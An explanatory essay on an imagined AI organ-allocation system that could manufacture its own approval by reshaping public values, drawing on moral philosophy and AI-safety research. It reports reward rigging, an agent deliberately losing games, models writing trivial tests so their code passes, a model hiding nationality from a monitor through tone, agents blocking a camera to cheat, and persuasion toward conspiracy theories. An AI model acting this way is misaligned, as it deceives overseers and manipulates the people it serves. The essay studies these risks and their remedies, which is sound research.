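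Even if Enoch is right about evolution, the kidney system needs a separate defence. It encourages people to value years of life, which are also good, but the public already valued those. The dispute is about how many extra years of life would justify passing over someone who has waited six years, and a system trained on approval is rewarded for getting people to accept whatever number supports its rule. A realist could therefore trust much of what people believe because of evolution and still distrust what they learned from the app.

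### If approval makes a choice right

*Response-dependence* is the view that moral truth is fixed by how some class of judges responds or would respond. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) compares wrongness with redness. On an account of this kind, a tomato is red because it tends to look red to certain observers under certain conditions, and an act is wrong because it tends to make certain judges disapprove under certain conditions. A simple version for the kidney rule would be:

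the rule is right at time t if and only if the public at time t would approve of it, knowing all the relevant facts.

If this is correct, the system succeeds. The public of year ten knows the facts and approves of the rule, so the rule is now right. The verdict cannot be manufactured, because informed approval could not have gone to a wrong rule. Selective reporting would still fail, since a panel that does not know about the deaths on the waiting list is missing relevant facts. Tailored conversation would work, because it changes what people value without leaving them misinformed.

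The simple version also gives odd results about the past. Suppose a woman of 70 died in year three because the kidney she needed went to someone younger. The public in year three would have called that choice wrong, but the public in year ten calls it right. If the public at the time sets the standard, the later verdict cannot vindicate the choice. If the later public sets it, the system can make a past choice right by persuading people long after the woman's death.

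A similar change could affect what is good for an individual. As Street explains, Peter Railton held that a person's own good is what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. If Ann, fully informed, would want herself to want a long life, a long life is part of her good. If her attitudes change enough, it no longer is. The kidney app could change its users' attitudes in the opposite direction, so that they came to benefit more from the years its rule was designed to maximise.

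Street rejects realism and prefers views on which moral truth depends on people's attitudes "however we originally came to have them". Such views avoid the evolutionary dilemma because, if people's attitudes set the standard, it does not matter that evolution produced those attitudes without regard to any independent truth. But then it also seems not to matter that the kidney system produced some of them.

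Someone who holds such a view can still say that people make moral mistakes. In one version that Street describes, a judgment is true for a person if she would still accept it after testing all her values against one another. A panel member who approves of the rule because she resents old people might find that her resentment conflicts with the rest of her beliefs about fairness. She might also hate being manipulated, and withdraw her approval once she learned how the app had won it. But if the app had also changed her values about fairness and manipulation, she would find nothing wrong with her approval.

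Other accounts avoid this result by requiring more than approval. Koons (2003) notes that some philosophers call an action right if it *merits* a certain response. On this view, the system can make people approve of its rule without making the rule merit approval. But somebody still has to judge what merits approval, so the health service is again treating the panel's verdict as evidence.

### Fixing the standard to present attitudes

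Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a paper first published in 1989, defines a value as something that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then asks which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. One answer to the question about "we", which philosophers call rigidifying, is that the word always refers to people with the attitudes they actually have now. The account of the kidney rule becomes:

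the rule is right at any time if and only if today's public would approve of it, knowing all the relevant facts.

The system can no longer make its rule right by changing the public, even if a later public demands fewer extra years of life in return for passing over older patients. The health service could also ask today's public instead of waiting for the panel.

But the same protection rules out moral improvement. In 1958, few Americans approved of interracial marriage. If a speaker then had fixed "right" to the attitudes of the time, later approval could have shown such marriages to be right only by revealing what people in 1958 would have thought if better informed. Any deeper change in what Americans valued would have moved them away from the standard, however admirable that change seems now. A standard fixed to today's attitudes would likewise lock in any moral mistake today's public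 is making about kidneys.

Street points out that another group could fix the word to its own attitudes. Today's public could then truly say that the rule is wrong, and the panel of year ten could truly say that it is right, because each would mean something different by the word. Neither would have a standard outside its own attitudes to show that the other was mistaken.

Philosophers are still debating this objection. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to Timothy Williamson, accepts that realism in his sense may be easy to establish, but argues that realists have also wanted moral facts to settle what to do. If "right" meant one thing in year one and another in year ten, the health service would still have to decide which meaning to follow when the next kidney arrived.

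### Judges under ideal conditions

The account could instead depend on better judges than any actual public. In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that moral claims are about how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, and is impartial, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) lists Firth's proposal among the relatives of theories that define value by people's dispositions.

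An ideal observer would know about every death on the waiting list, imagine what each patient went through, and not be misled by anyone's app. *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* (Lillehammer, 1999) describes a similar view about reasons for action, on which reasons depend on how people would respond in favourable circumstances, regardless of what they actually think. If moral truth works this way, the kidney panel's approval is only evidence of what better judges would say, and changing the panel would weaken that evidence.

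However, Firth's requirement that the observer be "otherwise normal" could again allow the system to influence the standard. If most people have come to care less about waiting time, a normal person in year ten cares less about it than a normal person does now. Giving her more facts and a better imagination might not reverse the change. Defining "normal" by today's public would prevent this but also bring back the problem of preserving today's mistakes.

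*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a related standard as a goal for a superintelligent AI, though not as a theory of moral truth. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In the simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. In another example, Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI would predict that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it would not count killing Steve as what Fred wants.

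This method could correct some of the kidney system's influence. If the app had taught a user to resent old people and she wished she didn't, the extrapolation would discount her resentment. But if she had come to value years of life over waiting time and was content with that, the extrapolation would probably keep the change, at least if it started from who she was by year ten.

Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include how people would influence one another as they "had grown up farther together". It might leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television, depending on what people want their extrapolated wishes to take into account. But the system could change what people want taken into account, too. People who had enjoyed ten years of tailored conversation might want its effects included, while people who had never used the app might want them left out.

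### Defining "not manipulated"

A theory that relies on ideal judges needs a definition of "ideal" other than "judges correctly". Otherwise even squareness would depend on somebody's response, because a shape is square if and only if a perfect detector of squares would identify it as square. Similarly, perfect kidney judges would approve of all the right rules and no others, but knowing this would not help anyone choose a panel.

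Some of the conditions are easier to state without taking a moral position. People can agree that a judge should know how many patients died, have no relative on the waiting list and avoid contradicting herself. It is harder to define "not manipulated" this way, because the tests of legitimate influence conflict and many depend on what counts as good reasons or a fair hearing. The health service could avoid this difficulty by excluding all of the system's influence. Whether the system influenced a judgment is a question about causes, so nobody would first have to decide which influences were good. But the exclusion would also remove any true moral lesson that people had learned from the system, and it would leave the biases they had acquired from everyone else.

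Someone would also have to work out what the ideal judges would say. In Yudkowsky's proposal, programmers would write the procedure and the AI would carry it out. The AI would stop or call a programmer if people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic to predict. It would also need stronger agreement to steer people towards a particular outcome than to prevent one. A distant objection to the kidney rule would therefore count for more than equally distant approval.

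Yudkowsky was wary of letting people use this reasoning on each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement should be final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's real wishes over his protests. The kidney system would be in the politician's position if it predicted that an idealised public would approve of its rule. It might produce a slanted prediction in an afternoon, whereas influencing the real public would take it ten years, and no real person could contradict the prediction by voting.

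### Judging the future panel by today's standards

Expressivists think that a moral judgment mainly expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than a belief about a moral fact. Simon Blackburn argued that this does not commit them to saying that a wrong rule would become right if everyone came to approve of it. His "quasi-realism" aims to explain how moral judgments can express attitudes and still work like ordinary true-or-false statements.

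He replies that "the rule would be right if everyone approved of it" is itself a moral judgment, which people can reject by their present standards. Someone who objects to passing over a patient who has waited six years can object just as strongly to doing so in a future where an app has taught everyone not to mind. An expressivist can therefore sincerely say that the year-ten panel is mistaken.

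This reply allows for more moral improvement than fixing the standard to today's attitudes. People have standards for changing their minds as well as for allocating kidneys. A woman who favours giving priority by waiting time may admire people who have listened to both sides, and expect to learn from them. By her present standards, she could take a later panel's rejection of her view seriously if it followed a debate of that kind, but dismiss it if it followed ten years of one-sided conversation.

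By year ten, though, the health service's own staff will probably have used the app too. Judging by the standards they hold then, they may think today's public was sentimental about queues. They would be applying Blackburn's reply as correctly as people apply it now. Under expressivism, then, people can condemn manufacturing a verdict before it happens, but they can't be sure anyone will still condemn it afterwards.

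### When the health service does not know which view is true

| View | Does the shaped panel's approval make the rule right? | Main objection to shaping the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Robust realism | No | It destroys evidence about an independent truth |
| Simple response-dependence | Yes | None, if the later public approves of that too |
| Standard fixed to today's attitudes | No | It replaces the correct standard with another |
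| Ideal judges | No, unless the ideal judges share the change | It makes real judges a worse guide to ideal ones |
| Expressivism | No, judged by today's standards | Today's standards condemn it |

The system can make its rule right by changing the public only if simple response-dependence is true. A health service that was unsure which of these views is true might still think it had some reason to let the system try. Suppose the service gives simple response-dependence a 20% chance of being true, and gives the rule a 30% chance of being right if any of the other views is true. While the informed public rejects the rule, its chance of being right is 24% (0.8 × 0.3). If the system then wins everyone over, that chance rises to 44% (0.2 + 0.24).

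But the system could have raised the probability for the opposite rule by the same 0.2. It also didn't need to persuade anyone. Today's public already prefers waiting time, so on the simple view a rule based on waiting time would be right if the health service left people's values alone. The simple view therefore gives the health service no reason to change those values. The choice between the rules has to depend on the other views, and the manufactured approval adds nothing on those views.

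The health service could reject the simple view and still not know which rule is right. A realist needs judges whose values are at least loosely connected to the truth, and Street's argument makes it hard to show that anyone has such values. Fixing the standard to today's attitudes makes the answer easier to find, but it means giving up the hope that later people will judge better. Ideal judges are hypothetical, so someone has to predict their verdict. An expressivist can say now what would make a later panel worth listening to, but the health service would have to protect those conditions before the app changed what people thought of them.

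## Can a system be rewarded by judges it cannot influence?

The health service could try to protect the panel by changing what the kidney system is rewarded for. If the reward followed a standard that the system could not alter, the system would gain nothing by influencing the people who hold that standard. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out what this requires for systems that are still learning what to aim for while they act. The kidney system is in that position until the panel meets.

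### A child who chooses which parent to ask

Their main example is a child who is deciding between banking and medicine and will settle on whichever career a parent recommends. Banking would give her 10 points and medicine 1, because rewards are easier to earn in banking. She knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", so to get the most points, she asks her mother. She has chosen the answer by choosing which parent to ask, even though she seems to be finding out what she ought to do.

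Armstrong and colleagues call this way of learning *riggable*, because the learner can push the standard in the direction she prefers. In symbols, P(R | h) is the probability that she ends up with reward function R after history h, which is the full record of what she did and observed. Her average standard after h is

e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R, summed over all the reward functions R.

The process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy she follows. Otherwise it is riggable.

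A riggable process can lead a system to do something that is a mistake by every available standard. Suppose the child loses 1 point on either standard if she asks her mother. She still asks her mother, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point she would get as a doctor. Yet asking her father scores higher on both standards, by 10 to 9 on the banker's and 1 to 0 on the doctor's. The kidney system could similarly pay for a publicity campaign that both the old public and the new one thought a waste of money, because the new public scored everything else more generously. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

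A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world fix the standard and the learner can only gather evidence about those facts. For each possible world μ, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) that do not depend on anything the learner does, and

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all the possible worlds μ.

The child would be in this position if her parents always agreed. Asking either one would simply tell her which world she lived in.

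An unriggable process can fall short of this, because it only has to keep the average out of the learner's control. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether a system plays chess as white or black, and it should try to win with whichever colour it gets. Before the toss, it can press a switch that reverses its goal, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Whether or not it presses the switch, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a win by white, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the system presses the switch and loses every game on purpose.

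The kidney system could do something similar without persuading anyone. Suppose it serves two regions with opposite views about waiting time and chooses which region's panel judges each rule. If it sends each rule to the panel that already favours it, both rules win approval.

### What the judges would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They illustrate it with a system told to pursue a goal written on a note in an envelope. If the system must pursue the goal somebody wrote an hour ago, it cannot change that goal. If it must pursue whatever goal the envelope contains in an hour, it can write its own. Their remedy is to tell it to pursue the goal somebody *would* have written if nobody had switched the system on. The system could still put its own note in the envelope, but the note would not be evidence of what that person would have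 written.

To apply the remedy, designers pick a default policy π, such as doing nothing. They then give each reward function the probability it would have had if the system had followed that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h), summed over all the histories h.

The researchers tested this in a simulation of the career example. The learner moved around a small grid that contained both parents, some money (for a banker) and a stethoscope (for a doctor). It lost 0.1 points for each move. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct, even though the father stood closer.

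| What the parents say | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (learner knows) | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (learner knows) | Avoids both parents and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Learner does not know, and they may disagree | Asks the father: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
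| Learner does not know, but they agree | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary learner knows what both parents would say and avoids hearing it. Until it asks, it weights the two careers equally, so by its own count the money earns 4.9 points. A kidney system that expected an unfavourable survey might likewise gain by getting the health service to postpone it.

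The remedy moves control of the standard from the learner to whoever picks the default. If the researchers had made walking to the father the default, medicine would have been the correct career in the first row. In the kidney case, the health service would again have to decide what counts as doing nothing.

Somebody would also have to predict the verdict people would have given without the system's influence. In the simulation, the learner can ask the mother, but after a national app has been in use for ten years, nobody can ask the public what it would have thought without the app. The remedy stops rewarding the system for changing people, but it does not stop the system from changing them by accident.

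### Six ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues, who compared moment-by-moment and final reward, also examined six other objectives. In the table, θ(t) is again the evaluator's state at step t, and R(s, a; θ) is the score an evaluator in state θ gives to an action. Each sum is over all steps.

| Objective | What the system maximises | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
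| Initial reward | Σ R(s, a; θ(0)) | Gains from the approval of changed evaluators | Locks in the first standard, and can still reward changing people |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ R(s, a; θ), averaged over the states the evaluator might have reached at each step without the system | Gains from creating a more generous evaluator | Ignores improvements that the system helps to bring about, and can still reward changing people |
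| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(s, a; θ(t)), using only policies that leave the evaluator to develop as they would have without the system | All influence on the evaluator | Rules out teaching, and often leaves nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | R(s, a; θ(t)) for the current step only | Campaigns that pay off later | Allows quick influence, and loses useful planning |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(s, a; θ*), where θ* is one chosen standard | Gains from the approval of anyone else | Somebody has to choose θ*, and it can still reward changing people |
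| ParetoUD | The scores of all reachable standards together, using only policies that each of them rates at least as high as inaction | Any result that a reachable standard rates below inaction | Gives every reachable standard a veto |

The first objective, which counts only today's standard, can still give the system a reason to change people, even though it sounds the safest. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek has one greatest ambition, to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He will not pursue it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to hate the life and rate each step of it at −10.

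Under initial reward, the assistant does best by turning Derek into a poet and keeping him at it, because his later misery does not count. Derek can fulfill his current ambition only by becoming someone who no longer has it, so the assistant changes what he wants. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had left him alone. Myopic reward does too, because encouraging him scores well immediately.

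The kidney system could treat older patients in a similar way. Suppose today's public most wants a shorter waiting list, and developers fix that as the standard. The system could shorten the list by persuading people over 70 that they would be selfish to ask for a transplant. This might appall today's public, but their objection would affect the system's score only if the developers had thought to include it.

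Fixing the standard protects it from the system's influence, but it does not protect people, because it can give the system a reason to stop them from changing. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when training starts, the system earns the most initial reward by showing him more of them for ever. If he stopped believing by chance, the system would score best by getting him to believe again. Similarly, a kidney system trained on today's preference for waiting time would do better if the public never reconsidered, since people who changed their minds might replace the rule.

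Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave Bob and Derek alone and avoid clickbait, but they also leave the tired Diana on her couch. A privileged standard can also leave Bob and Derek alone and avoid clickbait, but only if somebody picks a suitable standard for each case.

ParetoUD is the most interesting of the six for a disputed moral choice, because it allows influence that everybody would welcome. "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability", and "Pareto" means that no other permitted policy is better by one standard without being worse by another. For example, suppose Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but would be glad of either choice after making it. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so an assistant may encourage either career.

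Paired kidney exchange might pass this test, since it offers more transplants to people who want them without asking anyone to accept organ sales. The disputed kidney rule fails because today's public rates it below the current system. The objective also rules out any change that fails a standard the system *could* produce, even if that standard is foolish. If the app could convince people that short waits are bad for patients, the objective would rule out shortening them.

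Even a rule that requires unanimity can permit an influence that seems wrong. In another example from the paper, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD favours this because every version of Charlie prefers it to inaction, but his rating of his day falls from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

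### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine a short horizon with a far-sighted judge. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected rewards from all later steps.

MONA instead maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how much the action will help later on. The system can still learn to follow a long plan, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step. An action earns nothing from what actually happens afterwards, so the system has no incentive to set up a future approval.

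For the kidney system, each month's explanations could be one step. An overseer would rate them before anyone knew how they had affected the public, and the panel's verdict would never be used in training. The system would then be rewarded for a ten-year campaign to change how people value a year of life only if the overseer thought each month's part of it worthwhile.

The Google DeepMind researchers compared the two methods in three settings. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them, so it helped to set the standard for its own work. After ordinary training, it wrote correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its code passed these but did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the withheld ones. Both models received the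 same rewards, but only ordinary training credited the test-writing step with the reward for the code.

In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. Another model, the monitor, penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, and the monitor missed this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

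The loan experiment also shows that the protection can easily fail. In one version, the researchers stopped using the overseer's rating of each summary as the reward. They instead gave the summary to a separate decision-making model that was no longer learning, and used the result. The model being trained soon learned to hide nationality in its summaries again. An action's reward must therefore depend on how good it looks beforehand, not on how it turned out.

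This is almost the opposite of training with hindsight, which made the shopping chatbots more honest by showing evaluators a simulated result. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can help with flattery in a single response, but they expect it to encourage longer schemes and would rather deal with flattery in other ways. The health service's overseers could still read last year's survival figures before rating this year's explanations, because under MONA, this year's ratings would not reward last year's actions.

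MONA still rewards the system for swaying the overseer within a single step. An explanation that flatters her or leaves out the older patients could score well as soon as she reads it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately. Small steps might not help if each explanation were harmless alone but a thousand of them together were misleading. The overseers would also live among people who use the app, and perhaps use it themselves, so their standards could drift over ten years even though nothing rewarded the system for changing those standards.

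### The good moves that an overseer rejects

The main drawback of MONA is that the system will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later called it brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it. Partly for this reason, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025. They proposed it for much more capable systems, whose schemes people might be unable to detect.

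The kidney rule could be the moral equivalent of Move 37. Most of the public thinks the rule is a mistake, and an overseer who shared that view would reject every step towards it. Go has fixed scoring rules, so the end of the game could show that the experts had been wrong about the move. With no such test for the kidney rule, a panel that came to admire it might have recognised its merit or might have lost sight of what was wrong with it. Using MONA means giving up good surprises to avoid bad ones, which makes more sense when nobody can tell them apart.

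An overseer could try to see further by asking better forecasters. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a prediction market or a research team, but they warn that traders in the loan experiment might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and say nothing about the cheating. A market in the kidney panel's verdict would have the same weakness. If the system published a slanted report, traders who expected it to sway the panel would bet on approval, and the overseer would reward the slant without noticing it.

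There has been little work on how MONA performs with imperfect overseers. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports a small pilot by an independent researcher, based on the third of the original settings. A simulated agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can double its reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original team's published data, agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA training with a perfect overseer, they never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

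Heath replaced the perfect overseer with models trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The pilot used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may simply have learned very little. The result does not show whether an imperfect overseer would stay safe once the agent became competent.

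### What a fixed judge costs

The system cannot corrupt a judge whose standards never change, but such a judge also cannot recognise a moral advance that people reject today. If the health service trains the system on the present public's standards, it will reward the system for sharing the public's mistakes, which are why a later verdict seemed worth waiting for.

Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics. They say a learning process that people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, its designers must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking a parent. For the kidney system, they would have to define a fair hearing and an uninfluenced panel before the first year, using that year's standards.

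The earlier illustration of 100 disputed rules, 30 right and 70 wrong, roughly shows the stakes. Today's public rejects them all, so a judge fixed to its standards adopts none. We can suppose first that each right rule would improve on the present system as much as each wrong one would worsen it, and then that the improvement would be three times as large as the harm.

| Judge | Right rules adopted | Wrong rules adopted | Net benefit, equal stakes | Net benefit, right rules count triple |
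|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed to today's public | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unshaped later panel | 24 | 14 | 10 | 58 |
| Partly shaped panel | 27 | 42 | −15 | 39 |
| Fully shaped panel | 27 | 63 | −36 | 18 |

With equal stakes, the fixed judge does better than either shaped panel, although it never improves anything. When right rules count triple, the fixed judge does worst. That weighting might fit a society that still has a practice like the ban on interracial marriage, where refusing to change does great harm. But the fully shaped panel's 18 points aren't evidence of good judgment, because adopting all 100 rules without asking anybody would score 20 (90 − 70).

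The unshaped later panel does better than the fixed judge in both columns, which makes the counterfactual remedy and natural shifts reward attractive. Both allow for moral change that would have happened without the system. Most Americans came to approve of interracial marriage without help from an AI system, and a standard of this kind could have reflected that change. It would miss only the improvements that the system caused, such as a better understanding of what dialysis patients go through, but an unshaped panel is difficult to find.

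### Reviewing the standard every year

The health service could fix the standard for one year at a time. The system would serve the standard the public held at the start of the year, and the public could change it at the next review. Carroll and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which a system makes a new plan at every step by whatever standard the person then holds. This helps Derek, the poet, because the assistant stops encouraging him once he hates poetry. But it doesn't help Bob if he has come to believe conspiracy theories, because he then asks for more of them and each new plan provides them.

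Annual reviews of the kidney rule could have the same problem. Suppose the public starts by demanding 900 years of life for each percentage point of older patients' share, and ordinary use of the app lowers the figure by 30 a year. The rule delivers 757, so the public would reject it at the first four reviews and accept it at the fifth, when the figure reaches 750. Each year's change would be under 5%, so a limit of 5% a year would not catch the drift. A limit on the total change since the first year would catch it, but would also block a moral advance of the same size.

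Pausing the app before each review might help. If 82% of the app's effect survived each month, as in the slower of the earlier examples, a year without the app would leave about 9% of it. If only 40% survived, three months would leave about 6%. The pause would not remove any influence that never fades, and patients would have to manage without the app during it.

Developers also have to keep annual reviews out of the system's long-term training. If they selected the versions that did well at successive reviews, they would again favour any version that had made its reviewers easier to please.

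### Panels that learned from different systems

The health service could also have different systems shape different panels. Suppose one region uses a system that favours years of life and another uses a rival that favours waiting time. The first region's panel approves 90% of right rules and 60% of wrong ones, like the partly shaped panel. The second region's panel approves 60% of right rules and 10% of wrong ones. If the two panels make their mistakes independently, both approve 54% of right rules and 6% of wrong ones, a ratio of 9 to 1 compared with the unshaped panel's 4 to 1. Approval by both panels would raise the probability that the kidney rule is right from 0.3 to about 0.79.

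The arrangement works only if each panel can tell good rules from bad at least somewhat. Suppose one panel approved 90% of rules and the other independently approved 10%, regardless of whether the rules were right. Both panels would then approve the same 9% share of right rules and wrong ones, so their agreement would not be evidence that a rule was right. The panels' mistakes would also overlap, since people in both regions watch the same news and went to similar schools. And even a right rule would often fail to get both panels' approval.

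If the systems serve separate regions, another safeguard would be to reward each one only for the verdicts of a panel it does not serve. The first system could then spend ten years changing its own users without affecting its score. The panel would still consist of later judges, who might have learned something that people today have not. The health service would also not need to predict a verdict that nobody gave.

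This safeguard would fail if the two systems were copies of each other. If one company supplied both regions and trained a single model on the combined verdicts, a habit of slanting explanations towards years of life would make both panels more sympathetic to that view, and each copy would benefit from the other's influence. Krueger and colleagues tried a similar safeguard in their simulated news service, and it did not work well. Using models from rival companies would be better, but those models might still share the same bias.

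## How could anyone tell that a verdict had been manufactured?

To detect a manufactured verdict, the health service would have to find out how much the system changed people's approval of the kidney rule, and whether the system could have persuaded them to approve of a rival rule just as easily. To answer either question, the health service would need to set up a comparison group before the app launched.

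Asking panel members whether the system had manipulated them would not be enough. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. Some students had a chatbot that was wrong in each of the first four conversations, and saw the correct answer after each one. They noticed that it was often wrong, but thought honest error (5.7 out of 7) about as likely as an instruction to mislead them (5.9). Other students never saw the correct answers, as a kidney panel would not, and a chatbot that had been wrong every time still persuaded them 48% of the time.

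### Panels with and without the system

Suppose the health service picks a random 1% of adults before the launch and has human staff, instead of the app, give them explanations. Ten years later, 500 of them and 500 app users judge the rule. In this invented example, 41% of the unexposed group and 62% of the users approve. Since chance decided who got the app, the groups should otherwise be similar, and the gap of 21 percentage points is an estimate of the app's effect. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

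Twitter created a group like this in 2016, when it introduced personalised ranking but left a random 1% of users with a feed that showed the newest posts first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used this group to measure how ranking changed the reach of politicians' posts in 2020. In Canada, ranking increased the reach of Conservative posts by 167% and Liberal posts by 43%. In six of the seven countries studied, the main right-wing party gained significantly more than the main left-wing one. The study did not measure whether ranking changed users' opinions.

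Even a large gap between the kidney panels would not prove that the verdict was manufactured, because the app's users might have learned something true. To check, the health service could give another random group a full and neutral briefing from an independent source. If 62% of this group also approved, knowing the facts could explain the users' approval. If only 45% did, most of the app's effect probably came from something other than the facts.

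*Just the Facts* (2026) tested a chatbot that was told to talk people out of conspiracy theories without using evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Its effect on belief was about 7 points smaller than usual, which suggests that facts normally produce much of the effect. But a system can choose true facts that all favour one side.

### The same system arguing for the rival rule

The health service could run the opposite-choice test as an experiment by giving another random group a version of the system that defends waiting time.

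In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a short trial of this kind with 1,092 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that argued for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, although an automated fact-check rated about 91% of the theories false. The model's success in raising belief was therefore no evidence that a theory was true.

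The averages don't show how often belief changed a lot. It moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, but in only 7% of those who heard the case for it. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then reduced belief by 11.0 points arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 arguing for one. A similar instruction might help less with the kidney rule, since there are accurate arguments on both sides.

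A trial in two directions also requires a system that argues equally hard in both. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it usually argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points. A system trained to defend years of life might defend waiting time badly, which would make the years-of-life rule look stronger than it is. Costello and colleagues used another model to check whether each conversation contained a real attempt at persuasion. The health service would also need to check how skilful the attempts were.

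The table combines the two designs. All the figures are invented, and each is the percentage of a group that approves of the kidney rule.

| No system | System defends years of life | System defends waiting time | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 42 | 41 | The system had little effect, or its influence also reached the group without it |
| 41 | 62 | 20 | The system can win people over to either rule, so their approval says little about either |
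| 41 | 62 | 40 | The rule's merits may have helped, but so may prejudice or a weak defence of waiting time |
| 41 | 62 | 60 | Something common to both versions moved people, such as shared facts or the app's display of healthy years |

Equal movements in percentage points can still be misleading. In the second row, the system persuaded a net 21 of the 59 people in every 100 who would otherwise have opposed the kidney rule, or 36%. The version defending waiting time persuaded a net 21 of the 41 who would otherwise have supported it, or 51%. Waiting time was arguably the easier rule to defend, even though both versions moved approval by 21 points. Costello and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing undecided people.

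Running the second version for ten years would mean campaigning among patients against the rule that decides their treatment. A trial of a few weeks would be easier to justify but could miss slow changes in what people value.

### Estimating what people would have wanted

If the health service has no comparison group, it could try to estimate how people would have changed without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using records of what a recommender showed people and what they picked.

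The method represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u(t), and an item, such as an article, as another list, x. The item's value to the user is u(t) · x, the sum of the products of matching numbers. The researchers assume that people are more likely to pick items they value more. They train a neural network to infer each user's next preferences from past choices, adjusting it until those preferences predict the next choice well.

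The network can then simulate a different recommender. It estimates a user's preferences, predicts what she would pick from the new recommender's list, adds that choice to her history and repeats the process. For a baseline, the researchers use a recommender that picks items at random, and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". They measure how far a real recommender departs from this baseline by

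D = the expected value of Σ [u(t) · x(t) − u_nat(t) · x(t)],

where x(t) is the item the user picks and u_nat(t) is what her preferences would have been under the random recommender. D is large if users now like what the recommender gives them much more than they otherwise would have.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. They compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement, one that planned ahead, and one that planned ahead but also had to score well by users' starting and natural preferences. The last column below subtracts the third score from the first.

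| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By starting preferences | By natural preferences | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Long-term, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

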